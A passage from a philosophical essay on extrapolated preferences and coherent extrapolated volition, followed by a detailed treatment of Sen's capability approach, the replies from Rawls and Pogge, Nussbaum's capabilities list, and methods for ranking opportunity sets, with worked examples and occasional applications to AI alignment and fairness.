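Nora has the same experiences in both rows but chooses differently. More experience does not remove the problem. If she repeats the two visits many times in the same order, her preference ends up close to 1/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. These numbers no longer depend on her starting preference, but they still depend on which place she visited last. If each visit moved her preference by a fixed amount instead, the order would not matter, but any difference in her starting preference would be permanent. So an AI that tested for only one of these influences, visit order or starting preference, could miss the other.

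Real people don't follow either rule exactly. With only a few experiences, the AI could model every order and see whether the answers agree. Ten experiences have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the AI would have to sample them. If nearly all the sampled Noras chose the sea, the order effects would be a minor source of error, but if they split evenly, it would be misleading to say that either life is what Nora would want.

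Choosing a starting point partly means deciding which changes count as learning. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral preferences change from one occasion to another, which leaves an AI with more than one version to follow. It separates "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from careful deliberation, from changes that an AI might ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. A nurse who gives a different answer at the end of a double shift may be tired, or something she saw that day may have permanently changed her view.

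Everyone's starting point also includes their culture. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) draws on historical research that traces present differences in values to institutions that disappeared long ago. It argues that shared beliefs can keep bad arrangements going even when individuals would gain from changing them together, and that an AI aligned with existing preferences would reinforce those arrangements. Extrapolation might help if people learned where these beliefs came from. But learning that a belief has an unfortunate history does not always weaken it, and Rawls was right that the history alone does not show the belief is mistaken.

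### Why anyone should listen to an improved self

Suppose these problems are solved and the AI knows exactly what Fred's improved self wants for him. Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that Fred might reasonably not care what that self wants. She thought that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person could care about, and that a fully informed self may be too different from the actual person to guarantee this connection.

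In a review, Norlin (1995) illustrates the argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her informed self needs a capacity for empathy that the woman herself may lack. With that empathy, her informed self wants her to be more tactful, but the woman may care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it.

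Rosati also doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate very different lives and still have a settled character from which to choose between them. Choosing a life of close attention to other people, or one of cheerful indifference to them, changes which things a person can appreciate. Sobel's later comparison with tasting ice cream is least helpful here, because trying a flavour doesn't change someone's tastes, and she can clear her palate with water before trying the next. An adviser has no similar way to remove the effects of having lived as a different sort of person.

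Norlin replies that these arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know. We could instead ask what the woman would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. That keeps the adviser more like her, though it may also let her limits affect what counts as good for her. If she cannot feel empathy, such an adviser might never learn what her friends feel. She could still learn that they have stopped inviting her to things, and if she minds that, she has a reason of her own to be more tactful.

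In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Gerald Beaulieu answers Rosati's claim that the theory leaves no proper place for people's ideals about what sort of person to be. He argues that the theory can take account of these ideals because they are already part of what motivates a person. This reply fits CEV especially well, since CEV's third change begins with Fred's ideals. Rosati allowed that an informed self could have authority if its point of view answered the concerns that led us to consult it.

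Railton's move from example to advice does not solve the problem either. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that what one person wants another to want may reveal only the first person's goals. John would like his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this does not show that cleaning it is good for the neighbour. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is the idea the definition was supposed to explain.

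Shemmer proposes instead that the informed self must be able to justify its advice. The actual person need not understand the justification, but someone he has good reason to trust must be able to. Suppose Fred's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require, and wants Fred to convert too. Fred would be unreasonable to convert merely because his informed self wants him to. Shemmer thinks the version with this requirement is the only coherent version of Railton's theory, and that even it does not match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

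An AI could detect many such cases by extrapolating Fred repeatedly. If the evidence permits either conclusion, some of the extrapolated Freds will probably convert and others will not, and the AI will see this spread. But if something in Fred's temperament makes them all convert, there will be no spread, and his present self will still have no good reason to follow them. So agreement among his possible future selves is not enough to give them authority over him.

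*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) raises a newer version of the worry, about things that are good for someone in themselves. In its example, David is miserable in a foreign country and does not know about a music festival near his flat. Zhuang asks how we could tell that David's informed self would want him to go. If we cannot tell, the account may be circular, because the festival is good for David only on the basis of what he thinks is good for him. If we can tell from what David already likes, his good depends on his present state of mind, contrary to Railton's aims. If we can tell only because his informed self would become a music lover, it is unclear why this gives the actual David a reason to go, since he may feel nothing when he hears music.

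The first part of this seems too quick, because facts about David's brain and the music may settle what he would want even if we don't know what that is. Railton also has an answer to the last part, because his adviser considers both a person's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. The festival may be good for David even if he has no interest in music now, as long as he would start to enjoy himself after twenty minutes. If he would need ten years of lessons to enjoy it, his adviser should probably suggest something else for this evening.

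Yudkowsky accepts something close to Shemmer's requirement when one human helps another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for others' own good. He does not apply this rule to a very powerful AI. Suppose Fred orders a genie to stop explaining and grant a wish that will kill him. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred a genie that would obey is hardly different from shooting him. This is persuasive when Fred would recognise the danger, as he would his own death, but much less so when the warning comes from a self he cannot comprehend. An AI might be right to act on such a warning, but it could not truthfully tell Fred that it was acting on his authority.

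### Reflection with real people

Researchers have begun to build systems that ask people to reflect, rather than predicting what they would conclude. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a language model guide each user through a dialogue about how an AI agent should behave, on the view that people often form their preferences in a new situation by thinking about it. This avoids the problem of an unfamiliar adviser, because the user reaches the conclusion herself. But it captures only the conclusions she can reach in a conversation, and Velleman's question about presentation now applies to how the language model words its prompts.

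*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a predecessor but does not assume that extrapolating what is good for people leads to a coherent endpoint. It aims to support people's flourishing throughout the development and use of AI. Designers who take this approach don't need to know what Fred would want after a thousand years of reflection, but they still need a way to tell whether a user who changes her mind next month has learned something or merely adapted to the system.

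In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran propose several conditions, including one they call reflective endorsement. With some subscripts left out, they write it as *J*(*τ*) = *D*(*τ*; *θ*), where *τ* is everything that happened to a person over some period, *θ* is her preferences at the end of it, and *D* measures how far she then supports what happened. The test uses a real person's later judgement, so nobody has to imagine a perfectly informed person.

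However, Sidgwick's contented pig would pass it, and so would a user whom a system had gradually taught to want only its recommendations. Kanwal and Tran also require limits on manipulation, and mention that one could ask for endorsement over a longer period instead of only at the end. Asking the user early, while she still had other interests, would be closer to Sidgwick's own solution. She could then object to what the system was going to do to her, if someone had explained it in terms she could understand.

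## Sen's objection that people need different amounts of the same goods

People can be content while lacking things that most of us would call necessities, either because they have lowered their hopes or because they are cheerful by nature. In *Equality of What?*, Sen argued that a cheerful disabled man has a claim to extra help that neither satisfaction nor primary goods, nor any mixture of the two, can explain.

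### One man under three rules

Sen argues mostly by working out what a principle implies for a particular person and asking whether we can accept the result. His main example is a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard".

Suppose someone has 100 units of income to divide between the two men. Let the pleasure-wizard's utility be the square root of his income, so that each further unit adds less than the one before, and let the disabled man's utility be half the square root of his income. If the disabled man receives *x*, their total utility is ½√*x* + √(100 − *x*). This total is greatest when one more unit of income would add the same amount to either man's utility, which happens when √(100 − *x*) = 2√*x*, so *x* is 20.

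| Rule | Disabled man's income | Pleasure-wizard's income | Their utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total utility | 20 | 80 | 2.2 and 8.9 |
| Equalise income | 50 | 50 | 3.5 and 7.1 |
| Equalise utility | 80 | 20 | 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Equalise utility when the disabled man is cheerful | 50 | 50 | 7.1 and 7.1 |

The disabled man is doubly worse off under a utilitarian divider, because he receives less income and also gets less out of it. Rawls's difference principle doesn't adjust his share for his disability, which the table represents only roughly by showing equal incomes. Only a divider who equalises utility gives him extra income.

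Sen's objection concerns people who are worse off overall and also gain less from extra income. He does not claim that utilitarians always neglect disabled people. If a little money would buy the disabled man a wheelchair that transformed his life, the next unit of income would do more for him than for the pleasure-wizard, and a utilitarian would give it to him. A utilitarian could respond to this objection by scoring the disabled man's gains more highly to reflect his moral claim, but the scores would then record our view of what he should get instead of how he feels.

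Now suppose the man is cheerful. Sen suggests he might be so because of, for example, a jolly disposition, low expectations or a religious belief that his disability is a just penalty for misdeeds in an earlier life. In the table, cheerfulness adds about 3.5 to his utility at every level of income. A utilitarian still gives him 20 units of income, because his cheerfulness does not change how much utility he gains from one more unit. A divider who equalises utility now gives him 50 instead of 80. Someone who compromised between the three rules would give him between 20 and 50, so never more than the pleasure-wizard gets.

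Sen concludes that if we still think the man should have help, the reason must be that he cannot do certain basic things, such as move about. He calls these things "basic capabilities". His other examples are meeting nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the social life of the community.

A critic could reply that a man with an ordinary income and a happy life needs nothing more, and Sen has no further argument against this. Sen's case is more convincing when deprivation has produced the contentment. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, describes a poor and undernourished woman who values a more comfortable life but has taught herself to desire only what seems realistic. She has an adaptive preference, meaning one she has lowered to match what she could get. Someone who measured only happiness might rank her above a well-fed, educated woman who hopes for more. The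 man with the jolly disposition is a harder case, but he can be happy overall and still want to visit his sister or vote in person. Building him a ramp would help him do these things without overruling his opinion of his own life.

### Goods and what they do for people

Rawls at first left such people out because he thought that hard cases could "distract our moral perception" by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen replied that ignoring disabilities for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also denied that the problem was confined to hard cases. People's needs vary with their health, longevity, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and even body size. A large builder in a cold city and a small clerk in a warm one may have the same income, but the builder has to spend far more of it on food and heating.

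Needs also vary with custom. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, quote Adam Smith's observation that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, while a day-labourer in Smith's Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The labourer needs more goods than an ancient Greek did to be able to go out without shame. As Basu and López-Calva explain, Sen therefore treats poverty as relative when we count commodities but absolute when we count capabilities.

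Sen accuses Rawls of "fetishism", meaning that he treats goods as if they were themselves a person's advantage. In Sen's view, advantage is a relation between a person and goods. For example, two people may each own a bicycle, but only one may be able to ride it to work. Utilitarians avoid fetishism because they value goods for the happiness or satisfied desires that people get from them.

This charge is too strong as a description of Rawls, who always said that primary goods are means. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002), Thomas Pogge says that defenders of resources will gladly grant that goods are means, and he applies Sen's argument to capabilities. Being able to move about is mostly a means too, because we value it for the places it lets us reach. If we must look past goods because they matter only for what people do with them, it seems we must also look past capabilities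 and measure how far people achieve their own ends.

Sen therefore needs a reason to stop at capabilities, and Rawls's view that people are responsible for their own aims suggests one. A man who cannot climb stairs can't change that by changing what he wants. So we can correct for his disability without also having to correct for his ambitions.

Sen also puts the criticism more mildly, calling his proposal a "natural extension" of Rawls's concern with primary goods. He observes that Rawls explains why these goods matter by what people can do with them, but then counts income instead of what income does, and the social bases of self-respect instead of self-respect itself. This would hardly matter if people were very much alike. Sen calls basic capabilities a partial guide to the part of morality that concerns equality, and accepts that their relative importance depends on the society.

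### Sen's formal model

Sen set out the steps from goods to capabilities more precisely in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Basu and López-Calva present his model in the following symbols, where the subscript *i* marks anything that belongs to a particular person.

- *x*ᵢ is the list of goods that person *i* has, such as a sack of rice and a bicycle.
- *c* is a function that converts goods into their characteristics, or useful properties, so *c*(*x*ᵢ) might be nutrition and transport. It has no subscript because a sack of rice contains the same nutrition whoever owns it.
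- *f*ᵢ is one way in which the person can use those characteristics. It converts them into functionings.
- *F*ᵢ is the set of all the ways of using them that are open to her.
- *b*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*c*(*x*ᵢ)) is the resulting list of functionings, such as being well nourished and being at work.
- *P*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the set of all the lists *b*ᵢ that she could reach with the goods *x*ᵢ, by choosing different *f*ᵢ from *F*ᵢ.
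- *X*ᵢ is the set of all the bundles of goods that she could obtain.
- *Q*ᵢ is her capability set. It contains every list *b*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*c*(*x*ᵢ)) that she could reach with some *x*ᵢ in *X*ᵢ and some *f*ᵢ in *F*ᵢ.

Saith illustrates the model with someone who owns rice and a bicycle, and mentions that a parasite can leave one person poorly nourished on rice that would nourish another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lena and Omar each have a bicycle and enough rice for 2,400 calories a day. Each burns 2,000 calories on a day at home and 2,400 on a day they cycle to work. Lena absorbs everything she eats, but Omar has a parasite and absorbs only three-quarters.

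| | Calories absorbed | Surplus or deficit at home | Surplus or deficit when cycling to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2,400 | +400 | 0 |
| Omar | 1,800 | −200 | −600 |
| Omar with a third more rice | 2,400 | +400 | 0 |

Lena and Omar have the same goods with the same characteristics, but different *F*ᵢ. Lena can go to work and still have enough to eat, while Omar does not have enough even if he stays at home. A third more rice would give him Lena's options. So would a medicine that killed the parasite, which would change his *F*ᵢ and add only the medicine to his *x*ᵢ. Someone who compared only their goods would see no reason to provide either.

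The model also shows why Sen wants to know *Q*ᵢ as well as *b*ᵢ. A rich woman who fasts for religious reasons may be as undernourished as Omar, but she could choose to eat. Her capability set contains many lists of functionings that his does not. To measure her actual well-being, Sen adds a valuation function *v*ᵢ, which turns a list of functionings into a single number (*Sen on well-being*, 2011). People may disagree about what that number should be.

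One weakness of the model is that *F*ᵢ combines very different influences. It shrinks if a woman breaks her leg or if her employer bans her from using the lift, and it does not show which happened. Pogge quotes a passage in which Sen accepts a similar point, writing that an illness and a violation of someone's liberty may reduce her capability in exactly the same way, and that a theory of justice cannot ignore the difference.

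In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) argues that Sen's objection carries over to AI systems. Researchers who treat unfairness as a problem of allocating resources have already decided what to measure. "Equal predictive accuracy", for example, combines a measure (accuracy) with a rule (equality), and researchers could question either. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 95 of every 100 words right for all its users. Someone who can type will correct the other five in seconds, but someone who dictates because she cannot type may have to send her message with the mistakes in it.

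### Rawls's replies

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls assumed that everyone's needs lie within a normal range so that he could settle what full and active participants in a society owe one another before turning to health care and mental disability. That order is reasonable, but it does not answer Sen's wider point, because needs also vary well within any normal range, as when someone does a builder's work or lives in a cold climate.

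Rawls answered Sen more fully in *Political Liberalism*, where he distinguished four ways people vary, which are their moral and intellectual abilities, their physical abilities, their conceptions of the good and their tastes. His arguments about responsibility and neutrality already dealt with the last two, but Sen's objection is mainly about abilities. For these, Rawls asks whether a person has the minimum needed to cooperate fully with others over a complete life. If everyone does, he thinks their remaining differences are compatible with justice, as long as people compete for positions under fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle limits the resulting inequalities. If illness or an accident takes someone below the minimum, society should try to restore her through medical care. He leaves the details to legislators, who will know how common each condition is and what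 it costs to treat.

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls added that the index of primary goods is flexible, because it covers what people can expect over a whole life. Suppose one citizen in ten will have a serious accident, and treatment costs 50 units. Each citizen can then expect care worth 5 units on average. Of every ten, one will eventually receive 50 units and nine will receive nothing, but all have equal shares in the index. Rawls can therefore allow people to receive different amounts of the same good according to their needs and still compare them by primary goods.

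This works well for injuries that anyone might suffer and doctors can heal, but less well for a woman who has never been able to walk and whom no treatment will help to walk. Legislators might pay for her wheelchair. If they did not, her rights, income and expected medical care could still match everyone else's, and the index would not show that she was worse off. Rawls set aside the most severe disabilities, though he did not deny their importance.

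Rawls also pointed out that he does not ignore basic capabilities, since he chose the primary goods by asking what citizens need to develop and exercise their two moral powers. This is true, but Rawls uses capabilities to decide which goods belong on the list, and Sen would also use them to compare the people who have those goods.

Rawls also replied that measuring capabilities requires taking a stand on which ends are worth pursuing, and that citizens with different conceptions of the good could not accept this. In *Justice: Means versus Freedoms* (1990), Sen answered that people differ in their ends and, separately, in how much freedom primary goods give them to pursue any ends at all. Suppose two women of the same religion want to make the same pilgrimage and have equal incomes, but one needs a companion and an adapted vehicle. She is less free to make the pilgrimage, even though they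 agree completely about what is valuable.

Sen seems clearly right about this, and Pogge, who otherwise sides with Rawls, also calls Rawls's argument a bad one. Pogge points out that capabilities such as nourishment and mobility, like income, are useful in nearly every way of life. Lowry, in *Beyond Equality of What*, sides with Sen but goes further, concluding that liberals cannot answer Sen's objection adequately while remaining neutral in the conventional sense. That may be true of a long list of capabilities that includes contested ideas about how to live, but it does not seem true of being able to eat enough or leave the house.

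### Pogge's defence of resources

Pogge defends resources better than Rawls did. Sen gives several reasons why people benefit differently from the same income, and Pogge argues that a well-designed resource measure can take account of most of them. For example, Sen observes that families often give girls less than boys. Pogge replies that anyone who counts each person's resources, instead of the household's, can object to this as easily as Sen can. If people need a certain income relative to their neighbours to take part in social life, the measure can include relative income. A measure that covers a whole life can also allow for the extra food women need in pregnancy and the different needs of children and old people.

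Differences in climate are harder for defenders of resources to handle. Pogge compares a worker who earns $900 a month selling fast food in San Diego with one who earns $910 for the same job in Alaska. Under Rawls's principle, the Alaskan worker would count as better off, although her additional clothing and heating cost more than the extra $10. Pogge admits that defenders of resources have neglected such cases. He proposes subtracting from income whatever people ordinarily need to spend to live and work in a place. If that came to $60 more in Alaska, the worker there would be treated as having $850, compared with $900 in San Diego.

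This is a good correction, but it makes the two approaches more alike. To know that we should subtract the cost of a coat, we have to know what a coat does for people in an Alaskan winter. Pogge accepts that a resource measure must rely on some account of what human beings need to function, but he rejects adjusting a person's share for the rate at which her own body or mind converts goods into functionings.

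Even then, Pogge allows for many disabilities. If a city uses silent traffic signals, he thinks it treats blind residents worse than others and should make up for this, perhaps by giving them guide dogs. He thinks the city also owes compensation to a child injured by a car, because everyone benefits from the roads. His measure leaves out only differences that social institutions did not help cause, which he thinks are fairly rare. But he concedes that this approach rarely produces equal capabilities. Blind residents may still get around less easily than sighted ones even when the city treats them fairly by his standard.

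Pogge also argues that Sen cannot establish his view just by pointing out that some people get less out of their resources. A disabled man may complain that equal resources penalise him for a body he did not choose. People without disabilities may complain that they did not choose their bodies either, and that they lose income if the state compensates him. The disabled man assumes that society should equalise capabilities, and the others assume that it should equalise resources, so neither complaint shows which assumption is correct.

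Pogge is right that unequal conversion does not settle what justice requires, but Rawls's own premises seem to supply the missing argument. In Rawls's later work, the parties in the original position assume that every citizen wants to advance some conception of the good. How well citizens can do so depends on their health and energy as well as their income. A party who might represent either a healthy citizen or a sick one would therefore want extra resources to go to people with poor natural endowments. Pogge finds this argument powerful against Rawls, but resists it himself because he rejects the original position as a test of justice. He objects that the parties consider only what people end up with, not whether institutions caused their disadvantages.

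Pogge does show that Rawls's theory helps people with poor endowments more than it may appear to. He writes a worker's contribution as *C* = *L* × *H* × *N*, where *L* is the number of hours she works, *H* is how hard she works and *N* is the quality of her natural endowments. Suppose two people work equally hard for 40 hours, but *N* is half as great for one of them. If employers paid in proportion to contribution, she would earn half as much. On Pogge's reading, Rawls compares income with hours worked, so he would count her as worse off and allow the gap only if it benefited the worst-off. This helps people whose disabilities reduce their earnings, but not an accountant who earns an average salary and spends a third of it on getting to the office in a wheelchair.

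### Whether extra help stigmatises people

Pogge's most distinctive objection is that citizens would come to see one another as better or worse endowed, because a society that compensates people for their natural endowments must rank those endowments. He thinks a society that counts only resources can treat most human differences as it treats eye colour. He asks how officials would compare a perfect memory with perfect teeth. He doubts that the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, was worse endowed overall than the labourers and clerks whose taxes would have paid for his mobility. He also notes that many disability groups reject the label, partly because other people use it to justify selective abortion or a lower priority for medical care.

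To limit what the state would have to judge, Elizabeth Anderson proposed that people have a claim only to the capabilities they need to avoid oppression and function as equal citizens. Pogge replied that her state would still have to write letters that began "Dear Naturally Disfavored". Anderson suggested that the state might even offer plastic surgery to people whom others shun for their looks. This example is uncomfortable because surgery would change the victim's face when the fault lies in how others treat her.

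Pogge has a similar worry about women. He thinks that talk of unequal conversion may suggest that women need compensation for inferior bodies, when laws and customs cause most of their disadvantages. This is hardly fair to Sen's own work, since he has written a great deal about those laws and customs. But the warning does apply to his model, because someone who looked only at *F*ᵢ could not tell a woman's illness from a rule that kept her at home.

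The objection about ranking is persuasive against a scheme that scores each citizen's whole set of talents and pays her accordingly, but much less so against one that secures basic capabilities. Officials who knew that Hawking could not walk could see that he needed a wheelchair without deciding whether his gift for physics made up for it. Pogge says that a claimant must show that she is worse endowed all things considered, since the people who pay may have limitations of their own. But this follows only if the aim is to equalise overall capability. A society that secures several basic abilities separately can help a brilliant physicist to move about and a healthy clerk to read, though it will still have to weigh these abilities against each other when money is short.

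Pogge's approach cannot entirely avoid singling people out, because an agency that provides guide dogs has to find out who is blind. The agency can tell blind people that the dog makes up for badly designed traffic signals, which is more respectful than telling them that they have inferior natural endowments. But someone who measures capabilities can say the same, since silent signals are one reason blind people find it harder to get around. In a later essay summarised by the Diversity Reading List, a defender of the capability approach argues that it deals with discrimination against disabled people better than a resource-based approach does.

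### Justice or solidarity

Pogge admits that a resource measure is vulnerable in two kinds of case. Some adults could not meet their own basic needs even in the most favourable society. Others live in such harsh conditions that they cannot obtain the unusual amount of food their bodies need. He imagines a group of six people, one of whom has a high metabolic rate and needs 50 per cent more food each day. The extra food takes six hours of work to produce, so this man asks each of the other five to work an extra hour alongside him. Pogge thinks that decent people would make sure the man had enough to eat as a matter of solidarity, but that he cannot demand their work as a right.

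Many readers will find the man's demand reasonable, since he wants only to be as well nourished as the others and offers to do his share of the work. Pogge says that duties of solidarity can be strict, but he also thinks that these duties give nobody a right to what they require and do not oblige society to do everything feasible. It is hard to see why the man's claim to food should be weaker than that of someone who is hungry because a neighbour took some of his ration.

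Pogge's view has the advantage of limiting costs. If justice always put the people with the least capability first, a society would have to keep spending on them as long as it could still improve their lives meaningfully, however much this took from everyone else's schools and hospitals. But this problem arises partly from giving the worst-off absolute priority. Pogge notes that a different rule might balance their interests against other people's more plausibly, and Sen never said that equal capability should override every other moral consideration.

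Sen has therefore shown that people with equal primary goods can still differ seriously in what they are able to do, and that we can notice these differences without ranking anyone's ends. He has not shown that every such difference is unjust, and Pogge gives good reasons to ask what caused a difference before deciding who should make up for it. But even if the five owe the man food only out of solidarity, they must find out how much he needs before they can help him, and they can't learn that from a record of equal rations.

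## Which capabilities count and how sets of them are compared

Anyone who compares people by their capabilities has to choose which ones to count, because a list of everything a person can do, from feeding herself and voting to whistling, would never end. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, called weighting capabilities "inescapably evaluational". That sounds like a concession to Rawls, who wanted a measure people could share without agreeing on what makes life worth living. If choosing and weighting capabilities requires such an agreement, then comparing people by capabilities is not much of a compromise between comparing them by their means and by their full ends.

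### Fasting and starving

The rich woman who fasts for religious reasons differs from a starving one in that she could eat. If the food she has been refusing disappeared, her diet would stay the same, but she would have less freedom. She could also no longer fast in the ordinary sense, because fasting means declining food that one could have had. Sen points out that standard economic theory values a range of options only by the one a person picks, so by that standard she would be no worse off even if she lost all her other options.

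Whether this loss makes her life go worse is a separate question. Sen distinguishes how much freedom a person has, how important that freedom is to her well-being, and how important it is in judging a society.

Functionings can still be a good guide to capabilities when nearly everyone who has an option takes it. Sen uses life expectancy in this way, since most people who can live longer do. In 1984 South Africa's income per head was $2,340, about seven times that of Sri Lanka or China, but its life expectancy was only 54 years, compared with 70 in Sri Lanka and 69 in China. South Africans did not choose these shorter lives, so the gap shows that they were less able to live long. Low turnout at elections or prayers is harder to interpret, because people may stay away for lack of interest.

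### Nussbaum's list

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who helped develop the capability approach, lists ten capabilities that count: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she uses the list to build a theory of basic justice, in which everyone has a claim to a threshold level of each capability. She also defends the list as a basis for constitutions, whereas some others use capabilities only to make comparisons.

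Each entry on Nussbaum's list of capabilities combines "internal formation with external possibility", as she put it in Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007). For example, to gain much from newspapers, a woman must be able to read, and the papers must be free to print what the government dislikes.

In essays of the early 1990s, Nussbaum called her view a "thick vague" conception of the good. It is thick because it covers ends in every area of human life, while Rawls's thin theory supports only a list of all-purpose means. It is vague because each society can specify these ends in its own way, so play might mean football in one place and carnival in another. She later presented her list of capabilities as one that people of different religions could accept for political purposes. In *Creating Capabilities* she declines to offer a comprehensive account of value, or even a full assessment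 of the quality of life in a society. Someone above the threshold for all ten capabilities may still find her life empty, and Nussbaum leaves that judgement to her.

Sen has refused to fix a list of capabilities. In a 2004 essay he accepted lists drawn up for particular purposes, but objected to a single canonical list that theorists choose without public discussion. A study of famine needs different entries from a study of university admissions, and people may change their minds about what matters when they hear from one another. Lundgard similarly proposes a participatory and democratic process for applying the capability approach to machine learning.

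Public reasoning works less well for people whom the public ignores. If the adults of a village agree, after long discussion, that girls needn't learn to read, Nussbaum's list still gives a girl there a claim against her neighbours. Sen could reply that a discussion without the girls was not proper public reasoning, but to take part they would need to be safe, educated and free to speak. So his approach seems to need its own short list of the capabilities people must have before they can discuss the rest.

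Critics of lists say that any list ranks ways of life. Nussbaum's list has entries for play and for other species but no separate entry for military honour, which some societies have valued more than either. Her main defence is that she lists capabilities, not functionings, so a monk can have every opportunity to play and never do so. Listing capabilities protects people who decline an opportunity, but they may still have to help pay for it, and money spent on playing fields cannot also be spent on shrines.

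The charge is more convincing against some entries than others. Health is useful in almost any life, and practical reason closely resembles the capacity to form and revise a conception of the good, which Rawls also relies on. It would be inconsistent to accept his list as neutral enough but reject Nussbaum's because of these entries. Concern for other species is more open to dispute, and a society could leave it out without abandoning the capabilities approach.

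A longer list also makes people harder to compare. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, used a partial ordering that leaves two lives unranked when each has more of something valuable, as with a healthy prisoner and a free woman with a serious illness. If a coin toss decided which of two people was ahead on each entry, one of them would be ahead on every entry half the time with a list of two, but only once in 512 times on average with a list of ten. Real deprivations tend to go together, so the method can rank more pairs than this in practice.

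### Counting options

A capability set contains many alternative lives, so we also need a way to compare whole sets. The simplest is to count the lives in each set. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) showed that counting is the only method that satisfies three plausible axioms.

- Any two sets that contain only one option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
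- Two options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing it from both, does not change how they rank.

By the first axiom, being able to work only as a baker offers as much freedom as being able to work only as a clerk. If we add nurse to both sets, the third axiom makes {baker, nurse} tie with {clerk, nurse}. Similarly, {nurse} ties with {driver}, and adding clerk to both makes {clerk, nurse} tie with {clerk, driver}. So {baker, nurse} ties with {clerk, driver}, although they have no job in common. By replacing one option at a time like this, we can show that any two sets of the same size tie.

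The second axiom puts {nurse, clerk} above {nurse}. Adding baker to both puts {baker, nurse, clerk} above {baker, nurse}, and therefore above every other pair. The same steps work for sets of any size, so the larger set always ranks higher.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive" and saw the result as a reason to doubt the axioms. One problem is that the third axiom ignores how similar the options are. Suppose one village has only a coach to the city and another has only a train, and a second coach company then starts serving both. The first village now has two nearly identical coaches, and the second has a coach and a train, but the axiom implies that they still offer equal freedom.

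Sen objected that counting ignores how good the options are. Someone choosing among three options she considers dreadful does not have as much freedom, in any sense worth caring about, as someone choosing among three she considers excellent. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces this problem to the first axiom. Suppose we weaken the other two, so that an extra option need not increase freedom but never reduces it, and the ranking of two sets must stay the same when an option is added to both but not when one is removed from both. The first axiom still leads to counting, except that we may stop at some ceiling beyond which more options make no difference.

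We could instead judge each set by its best option. That ranks the three excellent options first, but it implies that the fasting woman loses nothing when her food disappears. Foster describes a compromise for people who are unsure what they will want. It counts one set as offering at least as much freedom as another if, for every preference the person might turn out to have, the best option in the first set is at least as good as the best in the second.

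Foster's example is Jill, a new graduate who may prefer engineering to teaching or the reverse. We add that, in either case, she would rank clerical work, telephone sales and night cleaning below both. The table shows which set offers more freedom under each method.

| Sets | Counting | Best option, if Jill prefers engineering | Both possible preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: engineering. B: clerical work, telephone sales, night cleaning | B | A | A |
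| A: engineering, teaching. B: engineering | A | Tie | A |
| A: engineering, clerical work. B: engineering | A | Tie | Tie |
| A: engineering. B: teaching | Tie | A | No ranking |

The last column seems closest to what Sen wants. Teaching adds to Jill's freedom because she might choose it, while clerical work adds nothing because she never would. But to fill in that column, we had to know something about what Jill might value. The more possible preferences we allow, the fewer sets we can rank. If we allow every possible ordering of the options, one set offers more than another only when it contains everything in the other and something else. Rawls's parties, who didn't know their own aims, could likewise conclude only that extra means would not hurt them.

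Foster also discusses a proposal by Arrow to give each possible preference a probability and compare sets by the average value of their best option. If every ordering is equally likely, this can rank sets the same way as counting their options. For example, suppose Jill ranks ten jobs in a random order and her favourite scores 10, the next 9, and so on down to 1. The best job in a set then scores 5.5 on average if the set has one job, 7.3 if it has two and 8.25 if it has three, whichever jobs they are. Counting is therefore a reasonable method for someone who knows nothing about what people want, but ranking three good options above three bad ones requires some knowledge of what they want.

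We only have to know the range of things people are likely to want, though. For example, hardly anyone would choose telephone sales over both teaching and engineering. Knowing this requires much less than knowing all of Jill's ends, and people who disagree about religion could agree on it. So capabilities can be a middle way as long as the options differ in ways nearly everyone would notice. When people disagree about which options are good, they are again disagreeing about ends.

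In *Freedom counts* (2025), Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals for two identical individuals. When judging which menu offered more freedom, a large majority answered as if they were counting the hospitals. When judging which was better overall, most took the hospitals' quality into account, though in varying ways. More than 80 per cent preferred the freer menu overall at least once even though its best hospital was no better than the other menu's best, and sometimes worse. Ordinary people thus seem to use the word "freedom" in a sense closer to Pattanaik and Xu's axioms than to Sen's view. But someone acting on their behalf presumably cares about what is better for them overall, and on that question most respondents agreed with Sen that quality matters.

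### Preferences that have adapted

Even if valuing freedom requires some knowledge of what people value, Sen and Nussbaum distrust the answers people give when asked, because people may have lowered their hopes to fit what they could get. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen argues that desiring something is different from valuing it, and that a person can go on valuing something she has learned to be happy without. A weak desire is therefore poor evidence that she thinks the thing unimportant.

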